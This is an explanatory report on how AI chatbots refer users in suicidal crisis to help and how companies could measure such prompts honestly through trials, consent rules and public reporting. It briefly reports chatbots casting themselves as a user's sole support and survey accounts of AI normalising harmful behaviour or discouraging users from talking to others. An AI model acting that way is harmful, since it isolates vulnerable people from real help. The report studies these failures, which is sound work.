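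It is unclear whether chatbots should ask about a user's safety in nearly every reply or almost never. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7 percent of its replies. The Claude models asked in nearly every reply to a refusal but rarely recommended outside help. Chatbots that stopped referring users to outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could discourage users from seeking help elsewhere.

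The measure of persistence ended at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that paused to ask why the user didn't want to call would score the same as one that stopped making referrals altogether. The finding that chatbots seldom ask about barriers is similarly limited, because it covers only replies that also urged outside help. Nepal and colleagues note that nobody has tested which way of continuing the conversation best helps people seek help.

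### Experiments on how a chatbot refers

No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomised how a chatbot refers people in crisis. Koko's trial, in which a chatbot asked people about their reluctance and responded to it, dates from 2017.

An older experiment tested the same idea in a much milder situation. In *Considering patient safety in autonomous e-mental health systems*, Tielman, Neerincx and colleagues (2019) asked 160 people to imagine that they had trouble sleeping and to chat with a virtual agent. The agent either helped them contact a professional, tried to persuade them to contact one, or accepted that they didn't want help. Persuasion increased the intention to seek help among people who were doubtful or unwilling at first, but made no difference to those who were already willing. This suggests that an assistant should find out how a person feels about getting help before choosing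 an approach. But the experiment only measured intentions about an imagined problem, and in the Dutch helpline trial stated intentions rose without any increase in clicks.

Field evidence from routine therapy suggests that a chatbot can lead people into care. In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues evaluated a chatbot that helps people refer themselves to talking therapy in Britain's National Health Service. Self-referrals rose by 15 percent at services that introduced it, compared with 6 percent at services that used ordinary web forms. The study was observational, and the researchers work for the company that makes the chatbot. People who use such a tool have usually already decided to look for treatment, which someone in crisis may not have done.

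### Showing the number at once

An invented example shows how three possible policies differ. Dana, a 34-year-old in Ohio, asks an assistant late one night to help her write to her landlord about overdue rent. After a few drafts, she writes that she has been thinking about killing herself and that she can't tell her brother because he has enough worries.

Under the simplest policy, the assistant immediately tells Dana it is sorry she is in such pain and says she can call or text 988. She replies that she is afraid the hotline would send the police. The assistant repeats the number, and she closes the app.

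Assistants take the first step reliably when a user is as explicit as Dana. No study has followed people like her after they closed the app, so how likely she is to call is unknown. The closest figure is the 0.6 percent from the search advertisements. The only evidence on repeating the number is complaints from a few users.

The best argument for this policy is that the assistant has to do very little. Dana might leave after a single message, and she can still use the number an hour later. The professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed generally favoured referral because nobody can predict how a vulnerable person will respond to what a chatbot says. One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right, though he lived ten minutes from a crisis centre.

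The main objection is that the policy ignores Dana's reason for not calling. The helpline number may also be wrong. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) reports that chatbots commonly gave generic or American contact details in tests outside the United States, and warns that sending someone to a closed or nonexistent helpline can deepen their distress. Wrong numbers are mainly a problem when the model writes them itself, and a panel that uses a maintained directory can largely avoid them.

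### Talking first

Under the second policy, the assistant acknowledges what Dana has written and asks whether she is in danger right now. If she said yes, it would direct her to emergency help at once. She says no, so it asks what would make it hard to call someone, and she mentions the police. The assistant explains that counsellors send emergency services on only a small share of calls, but can do so without the caller's consent if they believe a life is in immediate danger. It asks whether she would rather call or text, and offers to help her write two lines to her brother.

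Research on screening supports asking directly about suicide, although in most studies the question came from a clinician or a questionnaire. The two trials of barrier-reduction messages give conflicting evidence on whether answering Dana's fear would make her more likely to get in touch. One professional in the study by Tang and colleagues recommended letting people choose between services because it reminds them that they have some control, but nobody seems to have tested this in a crisis. The only evidence for the message to her brother is the survey correlation.

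This policy deals with what is stopping Dana, but it takes time. Suppose talking first raised the share of users who contact a crisis service by 23 percent, the increase Koko reported. If the assistant gave the hotline number only at the end, losing 19 percent of users before then would cancel the gain (1 − 1/1.23 = 0.19), assuming they were as likely to call as everyone else. In the Dutch trial, more than a third of participants dropped out.

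A longer conversation also gives the assistant more opportunities to say something harmful. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 66.7 percent of people with active suicidal thoughts said AI had encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. The figure was 44.1 percent among people without such thoughts. However, people who used AI more often did not report more of this behaviour, so the amount of conversation may not be the problem.

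A company can avoid the delay by showing the hotline number in a panel straight away while the assistant asks what is wrong. Acknowledging the person before giving the resources, as in the reply that survey participants ranked first, takes only one extra sentence. The two policies therefore differ mainly in what the assistant does after Dana says no, which is also where current assistants differ most.

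### A warm handoff

Under the third policy, the assistant offers to bring a crisis counsellor into the same window. If Dana agrees, it passes on a short summary that she has approved, so she doesn't have to start again. It can also offer to send her brother a message.

This spares Dana from having to dial a number or open another app, the step at which a prompt probably loses most people. No published study seems to have tested such a transfer from a general-purpose assistant. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports a test of a similar system, in which clinicians called users of Sona, a mental health chatbot. A user's answer to a questionnaire item about thoughts of death or self-harm could trigger an alert. In the second phase, a classifier also checked conversations for signs of danger, and clinicians could text users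 as well as call them.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users screened | 624 | 650 |
| Users with at least one alert | 81 | 172 |
| Average time to the first attempt | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Users reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

The clinicians failed to reach most users, even though they acted quickly and the app had told users to expect a call. A live transfer might reach more people because they are still in the conversation. Of the 56 people the clinicians never reached in the first phase, 48 later talked to the chatbot again, so the chatbot could have offered them another chance to talk to someone.

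Seven users gave interviews about being contacted. They generally appreciated it, but several were surprised that a person had called. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the calls made anyone safer.

False alarms would take up much of the counsellors' time. Of 71 completed risk assessments in the second phase, 30 found neither recent suicidal thoughts nor a past attempt, and only one found current suicidal thoughts. That person described concrete plans and declined to make a safety plan. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and police officers visited. The person denied wanting to die and did not go to hospital. The clinician had good reason to act, but Dana is afraid of this kind of visit, so an assistant should tell her it could happen before she agrees to a transfer.

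Crisis lines might also struggle to meet the demand. If at least 1.5 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and one in ten accepted a transfer, counsellors would receive at least 150,000 more contacts a week. That is about as many as 988 receives now, although many of these users live in other countries and would need services there. A company could offer transfers only to users who seem to be in the greatest danger, but it would then depend on the assistant to identify them.

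Contacting Dana's brother would put no strain on crisis lines, and it might show her that she is less of a burden than she thinks. But for some users, the person closest to them is part of the crisis. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* had turned to AI because her only support was her boyfriend, and he was the one she was having problems with. Another could not talk to family or friends about being LGBTQ+ because they didn't know and might react badly. An assistant therefore needs to ask whom the user trusts before suggesting anyone to contact.

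## How to measure effectiveness honestly

No trial has compared the three policies in Dana's example. Before looking at any data, a company running one would have to decide whom to include, which prompt to show them, what to compare it with, which outcome to count, and within what time.

### Fixing the question

A usable question might be whether a panel with a one-tap call button leads a larger share of people to reach a crisis counsellor within seven days than a hotline number in the text of the reply. The study would cover American adults whose message crosses the classifier's threshold for the first time.

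The words "for the first time" ensure that a user with 50 flagged messages is counted once, not 50 times. Naming the comparison makes it clear that the panel could work better than the text and still be no better than showing nothing. The time limit matters because people may call hours after seeing the prompt, and a study that records only the first few minutes would miss those calls.

The company should also decide the smallest effect worth having. When planning the outreach trial in which self-harm rose, the researchers asked health-system leaders this question. According to the trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the leaders were unlikely to adopt a programme unless it cut the risk of a suicide attempt over 18 months from about 4 percent to 3 percent. A prompt costs far less per person, so a much smaller benefit would justify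 it, but detecting a smaller benefit requires a larger trial.

Publishing an analysis plan in advance lets outsiders see whether researchers departed from it. In their protocol for the Dutch helpline trial, Van der Burgt and colleagues planned an intention-to-treat analysis, with missing answers estimated. Their published paper instead uses only the participants who finished for its main analysis and presents the planned one as a check. Neither analysis showed more clicks with the tailored message, so the switch didn't change the conclusion, but readers can only know that because both documents are public.

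### Outcomes from weak to strong

| Outcome | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt shown | The trigger fired | Rises with a more sensitive trigger, even if nobody reads the prompt |
| Click | Someone reacted to the prompt | Includes curiosity and slips, and misses people who dial by hand |
| Connected contact | Someone reached a counsellor | Includes people who would have called anyway |
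| Distress days later | How people felt after the first relief had passed | Many people do not answer |
| Self-harm | Whether people came to physical harm | Records miss injuries that nobody treats or recognises as self-harm |
| Death | Whether people survived | So rare that even huge trials may miss an effect |

*Design considerations for developing measures of policy implementation in quantitative evaluations* (Smith, Levy and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 988 that divides outcomes in a similar way. The study classes call volume and answer rates as implementation outcomes, timely care as a service outcome, and suicide attempts, deaths and emergency visits as health outcomes. A company that has counted only clicks has evidence about implementation, but not about care or health.

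A randomised trial that counts hotline contacts is better evidence than a graph of suicides before and after a prompt's launch, because the trial has a comparison group. This is true even though suicides are the more important outcome.

Evaluators also need to compare the number of contacts with the number of people in need. Anderson (2026), in *Measuring Whether Behavioral Health Crisis Systems Reach People in Need*, argues for measuring "effective coverage", the share of people in need who get a service good enough to help them. Contacts can rise while coverage falls if the number of people in need grows faster. For an AI assistant, the people in need include those whose messages never triggered the prompt.

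### How many people a trial needs

The usual formula for comparing two rates is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the rates the researchers expect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If a new prompt raised the share of people who contact a helpline from 4 to 5 percent, the calculation would be:

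7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0475) / 0.0001 = about 6,700

For the Dutch trial's expected rates of 39 and 49 percent, the formula gives 382 people per group. The protocol, which uses a slightly different method, gives 388. All the rates in the next table are assumptions.

| Outcome | Assumed change | People per group | Who could run the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a helpline | 4% to 5% | 6,700 | A large helpline, a search engine or an AI company |
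| Self-harm | 2.0% to 1.9% | 300,000 | A large platform working with a national health service |
| Death by suicide | 100 to 95 per 100,000 | 6.1 million | Several platforms together, with access to death registers |

The Dutch helpline enrolled 1,222 people in about two months, so it would need nearly two years to enrol the 13,400 people for the first trial. If 1.5 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, OpenAI would have 13,400 such users in about an hour and a half. The second trial, which needs 600,000 people, is too large for ordinary medical research. The four health systems in the outreach trial enrolled 18,882 patients in three and a half years, and at that pace they would need more than a century to enrol enough people.

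Trials of therapy can be far smaller. *Telehealth Brief Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Suicide Prevention* calculated that it needed 41 people per group, expecting 20 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other to attempt suicide. The formula above gives about 62 per group for the same one-sided test. Both numbers are small because the patients were at very high risk and the treatment was intensive, neither of which applies to a prompt.

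The assumed changes in self-harm and death are also optimistic. If the prompt works only by bringing one more person in 100 to a counsellor, each of those contacts would have to lower a person's risk of self-harm by 10 percentage points, five times the group's average risk, for the group's rate to fall from 2.0 to 1.9 percent. If everyone starts at the same risk of death and each contact cuts that risk by 20 percent, deaths in the whole group would fall from 100 to 99.8 per 100,000. A trial would need about 3.9 billion people per group to detect that difference.

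No trial can measure that, so researchers have to test the steps separately, with one large trial to count additional contacts and other studies to measure the effect of a contact. Hospital records are still useful for detecting harm. With a million people per group and self-harm at 2 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 0.04 percentage points on either side of the estimate. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* reported an increase in self-harm of more than 0.6 points, and a trial of this size would detect a small fraction of that.

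### Changing the wording while everyone keeps access to help

The easiest trial to run gives everyone a route to help and varies only how the prompt presents it. The company assigns each flagged user to a version at random, shows that user the same version every time, and compares everyone assigned to each version. If it randomises each display instead, frequent users will see both versions, which will make their effects harder to tell apart.

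A trial that compares two versions of a prompt doesn't show whether either works better than no prompt, and dropout can also bias the comparison. Van der Burgt and colleagues had planned for 10 percent of participants to drop out, but 36.8 percent did. Among those who finished, 34.5 percent of the people given the general advice were men, compared with 28.5 percent of those given the tailored message (P = .03). The difference may be chance, or the two texts may have led different kinds of people to drop out, in which case those who finished were no longer randomly divided between the groups.

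Estimating the missing answers only partly solves this problem. The Dutch researchers made ten estimates of whether each missing person would have clicked, then treated the most common one as a real observation, which makes the result look more precise than it is. The usual method is to analyse all ten sets of estimates and widen the confidence interval to reflect how much they differ. A better remedy is to use a measure that does not depend on people finishing a survey, such as the number of contacts the crisis line records.

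### Launching region by region

A company can also randomise places instead of people. In a stepped-wedge trial, every region starts without the new prompt, then regions switch to it one after another in random order until all have it. Researchers compare the regions that have switched with those still waiting. They can use regional totals of calls, hospital visits and deaths, so they don't need to identify individual users.

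Suicide prevention programmes in several countries have used regional comparisons. *Protocol for a stepped-wedge, cluster randomized controlled trial of the LifeSpan* describes a programme at four sites in New South Wales, Australia. The researchers planned to count suicide attempts from linked ambulance, emergency department and hospital records, and deaths from a national coronial database. Their main analysis compared the sites before and after the launch, and they used the rest of the state only as a check. If attempts had fallen across the state for some other reason, the fall would have looked like an effect of the programme in the main analysis. A trial of a prompt should make the comparison with other regions its main analysis.

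With few regions, a local event can still mislead, as a politician's arrest in Denmark did when Umbach and colleagues evaluated Google's panel for abuse-material searches. Regional death counts are also too noisy to show the small effect of a prompt. *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)* describes a programme that aimed to detect a 20 percent fall in suicides in a province that had 365 in 2017. Chance could easily move that number by 37 in either direction. In the high case of the earlier American estimate, prompts avert deaths equal to about 1.6 percent of suicides, which would be about six a year in that province. Staggered launches are therefore much better for measuring calls than deaths.

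### Comparing people just above and below the threshold

If a classifier triggers the prompt at a score of 0.70, a user whose message scores 0.701 sees it and a user whose message scores 0.699 does not, though their messages are probably equally worrying. Researchers can compare what users just above and just below the threshold do next, a method called regression discontinuity.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied Facebook's automatic deletion of violent or threatening comments by comparing users whose comments scored just above and just below the deletion threshold. It used each user's first comment within five percentage points of the threshold and gave closer comments more weight. A first deletion reduced the number of the user's comments that Facebook hid or deleted in the following week by about 0.12,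 from an average of 0.23 just below the threshold.

Some comments above the threshold were not deleted, and some below it disappeared for other reasons, such as user reports. The researchers therefore divided the jump in the outcome by the jump in the probability of deletion. The same calculation works for a prompt. Suppose 80 percent of people just above the threshold see the prompt and nobody just below it does. If 3.0 percent of those above contact a crisis line, compared with 2.6 percent of those below, the estimated effect of seeing the prompt is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 percentage points.

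This design is ethically attractive because the company does not have to withhold a prompt that it would otherwise have shown. But the result applies only to borderline cases. It can help a company decide whether to lower its threshold, but it does not show how prompts affect users who state a plan outright.

The estimate also includes everything else that changes at the threshold. If a high score also moves the conversation to a different model or sends it to a human reviewer, researchers can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effects of those changes. Facebook had already hidden many of the comments just below the deletion threshold, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could compare deletion only with hiding. In a long chat, a user whose message scores just below the threshold may cross it with the next one, which makes the two groups more alike and the effect look smaller.

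### Encouraging a random half to make contact

In an encouragement design, researchers encourage a random half of users to call a crisis line, because it would be unethical to stop suicidal people from calling. For example, everyone sees the hotline number, and half the users also see a message that addresses common fears about calling. If the message leads more people to call, researchers can use any later difference between the groups to estimate the effect of the calls.

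Suppose that the message raises contact from 4 to 5 percent, and that a week later 49.8 percent of the encouraged group are severely distressed, compared with 50.0 percent of the other group. The effect of contact is the difference in distress divided by the difference in contact:

−0.2 / 1 = −0.2, or 20 percentage points less severe distress

This applies only to people who called because of the message. Those who would have called anyway, or who never would, may respond differently.

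The calculation assumes that the message affects distress only by getting people to call. That is doubtful for a crisis prompt, which could also comfort people who never call or make them feel dismissed. If the message irritated people enough to raise the group's rate of severe distress by 0.1 percentage points, the observed difference would shrink to 0.1 points and the estimated effect of contact to 10 points, half the true value. The error is this large because the message gets only one person in 100 to call, so the calculation divides by 0.01 and multiplies any direct effect by 100.

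The design also needs about 980,000 people per group to detect a difference between 50.0 and 49.8 percent, and all of them would have to answer the follow-up. Even if the assumption fails, the simple comparison of the two groups is still a valid measure of the message's overall effect, which is what a company needs to know when it decides whether to show the message.

### Counting arrivals at the crisis line

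A crisis line can give each version of a prompt its own web link, phone number or keyword to text, all leading to the same counsellors. It can then report how many people arrived by each route and how many reached a counsellor, without passing on any names. The company showing the prompt doesn't have to reveal who saw it.

Counts of coded arrivals miss people who remember the number and dial it later. This has little effect on a trial that compares two wordings, unless one makes the number easier to remember. The problem is much greater when one group sees no prompt, because nobody in that group has a code to use. Researchers who relied on coded arrivals would then attribute to the prompt even the calls from people who would have found the line anyway. They would need the total number of contacts from each group, which a region-by-region launch can supply.

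Replacing 988 with a longer number would also lose the advantage of a short one. A button could read "Call 988" but dial a separate number that forwards the call, if the partners first check that forwarding does not delay callers or send them to the wrong local centre.

### Linking prompts to hospital and death records

Counting self-harm and deaths in a trial requires matching participants to their medical records. To protect privacy, the company and the health agency can use the same secret key to turn each person's name, birth date and phone number into a scrambled code. An independent body then matches the codes and publishes only totals for each group, so the company doesn't learn who went to hospital and the agency doesn't learn who confided in a chatbot.

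The match can miss self-harm because many users don't give a chatbot their real name or birth date. If it found only 60 percent of the self-harm in each group, the recorded rates would fall from 2.0 and 1.9 percent to 1.2 and 1.14 percent, and the trial would need about 504,000 people per group instead of 300,000. If the match works better in one group, it can create a false difference between the groups. Very small totals can identify someone, so the independent body has to withhold them.

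A health system can avoid the matching problem by testing prompts among its own patients. The outreach trial enrolled only people insured by the participating systems, so that insurance claims would also show treatment at other hospitals.

Any agreement should forbid commercial use of the data. According to Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything*, Crisis Text Line, an American service, created a for-profit subsidiary to sell customer-service products it had built with data from its users, including suicidal teenagers. People who heard that something similar had happened in a trial might well stop confiding in a crisis line.

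### When withholding a prompt is defensible

Withholding a prompt from someone who has just described a suicide plan is very hard to defend. Research has not established whether the prompt would help, and the person has no chance to object to its being withheld. In California, withholding it would also be illegal for operators of companion chatbots.

Researchers can avoid most of this difficulty by adding prompts where none appear now. A search engine could show a helpline to a random half of people who search about debt or loneliness, or an assistant could lower its threshold for showing one to a random half of its users. The other half would see no change. Withholding the prompt from a comparison group could also be acceptable for ambiguous messages, if the law allows it, the assistant still replies supportively and an independent ethics board agrees.

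The boards that reviewed the outreach trial had to decide whether it posed more than minimal risk. The researchers argued that the danger patients already faced was not a risk of the study, and that the study itself added little risk because both programmes drew on effective treatments and patients could refuse them. They seem to have been wrong about the skills training. A board that approves a trial of prompts should treat low risk as an assumption to test during the trial.

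### Consent

Asking for consent first changes who takes part. Van der Burgt and colleagues gave participants an information letter and a consent form, so their results describe volunteers. The outreach researchers obtained a waiver that let them randomise patients without asking. They told patients offered a programme that it was research and that they could decline, and they excluded anyone who had previously asked not to receive research invitations.

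Koko took a third approach in the trial by Cohen and colleagues. Motherboard reported that the young social media users in the trial had consented through Koko's long privacy policy. Vice's *research ethics* page describes the study as testing an unproven intervention on at-risk teenagers without informed consent.

A privacy policy is a poor substitute for consent, because few people read one and even fewer would expect it to cover an experiment during a crisis. Waiving consent can be reasonable for a trial of two wordings when the company could have shown either one to everyone. But an independent board should approve the waiver, and users should be able to opt out of research in advance. Linking users to their medical records is more intrusive and should require either their explicit permission or specific legal authority.

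### Stopping rules and follow-up

The outreach researchers planned to check for harm three times a year, starting 12 months after enrolment began. Their statistician reported the results to an independent monitoring board and kept them from the rest of the team. The researchers planned no early check for benefit because enrolment would end before half of the outcome data were complete.

Timing is harder for an AI company because an assistant could enrol its whole sample in a day, while hospital records can take three months or more to arrive. A rule for stopping the trial based on those records would then come too late to protect anyone in it. The company should start with a small share of users, wait for their records and expand only if the records show no sign of harm.

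Checking results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm or a false success. One solution is to demand very strong evidence early on and relax the standard later. The plan for *A community intervention trial of multimodal suicide prevention program in Japan* used such a rule, the O'Brien-Fleming method, which left a significance level of 4.9 percent for the final analysis instead of 5 percent.

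Researchers who ask people about their distress will find some who are in danger. They need staff who can respond, and they should tell participants beforehand what a worrying answer will lead to, including whether police might come. People who are shown the prompt and people who aren't must get the same follow-up, or the trial will measure the effect of the follow-up as well as the prompt. Even equal follow-up may help both groups and make the prompt's effect harder to detect. Researchers can limit this problem by interviewing only a random sample and relying on records for everyone else.

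### Ways to mislead

Some accurate figures are misleading because they don't measure outcomes, such as California's count of referral notices. Click-through rates are also easy to improve without helping more people. Onie and colleagues could have raised the click rate of their Australian campaign by almost a quarter by advertising only after searches for help with suicidal thoughts, but conversions would have fallen from 1,419 to about 170.

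Analysing only the people who reply is another common problem. It affected the main result of Koko's trial of barrier-reduction messages, in which Jaroszewski and colleagues heard back from fewer than half of the users. Analysing only those who stay can be just as misleading. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *UH3 Project* reports that patients in the outreach trial who stayed beyond three months had a lower risk. This could make the programmes look protective, although neither reduced self-harm overall.

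A user who stops mentioning suicide or closes the app may be safer or may have made an attempt, so an AI company should record the outcome as "unknown" rather than "recovered". Suppose that 300 of 1,000 flagged users answer a follow-up and 240 of them feel better. The company could report that 80 percent feel better, but the true share of all 1,000 could be anywhere from 24 to 94 percent, depending on the 700 who did not answer.

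Finally, a company can publish only its good results. If it tests 40 useless wordings, about one will appear to help at the usual significance level by chance. Favourable studies also get more publicity. 404 Media reported that the company behind the companion chatbot Replika was using a very positive study of its users to promote itself on social media and in interviews. A public register of trials, with a deadline for publishing each result, would let readers see which studies are missing.

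### A minimum public report

An AI company could report the essentials in one short table every quarter. All the figures below are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| People who used the assistant | 100 million |
| Times the prompt appeared | 900,000 |
| People who saw it | 400,000 |
| Share of those people who were at risk, according to clinicians who reviewed a random sample | 45% |
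| Share of all users at risk who saw it, estimated from a sample that includes unflagged conversations | 80% |
| People who clicked | 12,000 |
| People who reached a counsellor, as counted by crisis services | 5,000 |
| Additional people who reached a counsellor, estimated from a randomised trial | 1,600 (95% CI 300 to 2,900) |
| Severe distress after a week, new prompt and comparison | 48% and 49% |
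| Share who answered the follow-up, new prompt and comparison | 35% and 36% |
| Self-harm, new prompt and comparison | Awaiting hospital records |
| Trials finished and trials published | 6 and 6 |

A press release about this quarter could truthfully state that the assistant offered help 900,000 times, but the best estimate of the prompt's effect is 1,600 additional people. The report should also state what the trial compared the prompt with, because improving an existing panel is different from introducing the first one.

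The company should break the figures down by country and language, because a good average can hide a language in which the prompt never appears. It should publish the date of every change to the trigger or the wording, but not the search terms, and report complaints and any emergency dispatches it learns of. It should also include a row for hospital and death figures, even though these will come late and most companies may have to enter "not measured" for years.

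### Independent access to the data

A company chooses which conversations count as a crisis, which users to leave out and when to stop a trial. Any of these choices can change the result, and the company has a commercial and legal interest in how the result looks. Outside researchers can check these choices only if they can rerun the analysis.

The outreach researchers promised to release their data, with names removed, when they published their main results, and the trial's web page has the protocol and a guide to the data. Crisis conversations are harder to release because what people write can identify them, even under a false name. Researchers could instead send their analysis to a secure system that holds the conversations and returns only totals. A regulator or an independent body should decide who gets access, because a company could turn away critical researchers.

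Access also depends on the data still existing. Umbach and colleagues had little data from before the launch they studied, partly because Google keeps detailed search records for only 90 days. A company therefore has to agree, before a trial begins, to keep the records outsiders will need and to set a date for deleting them.
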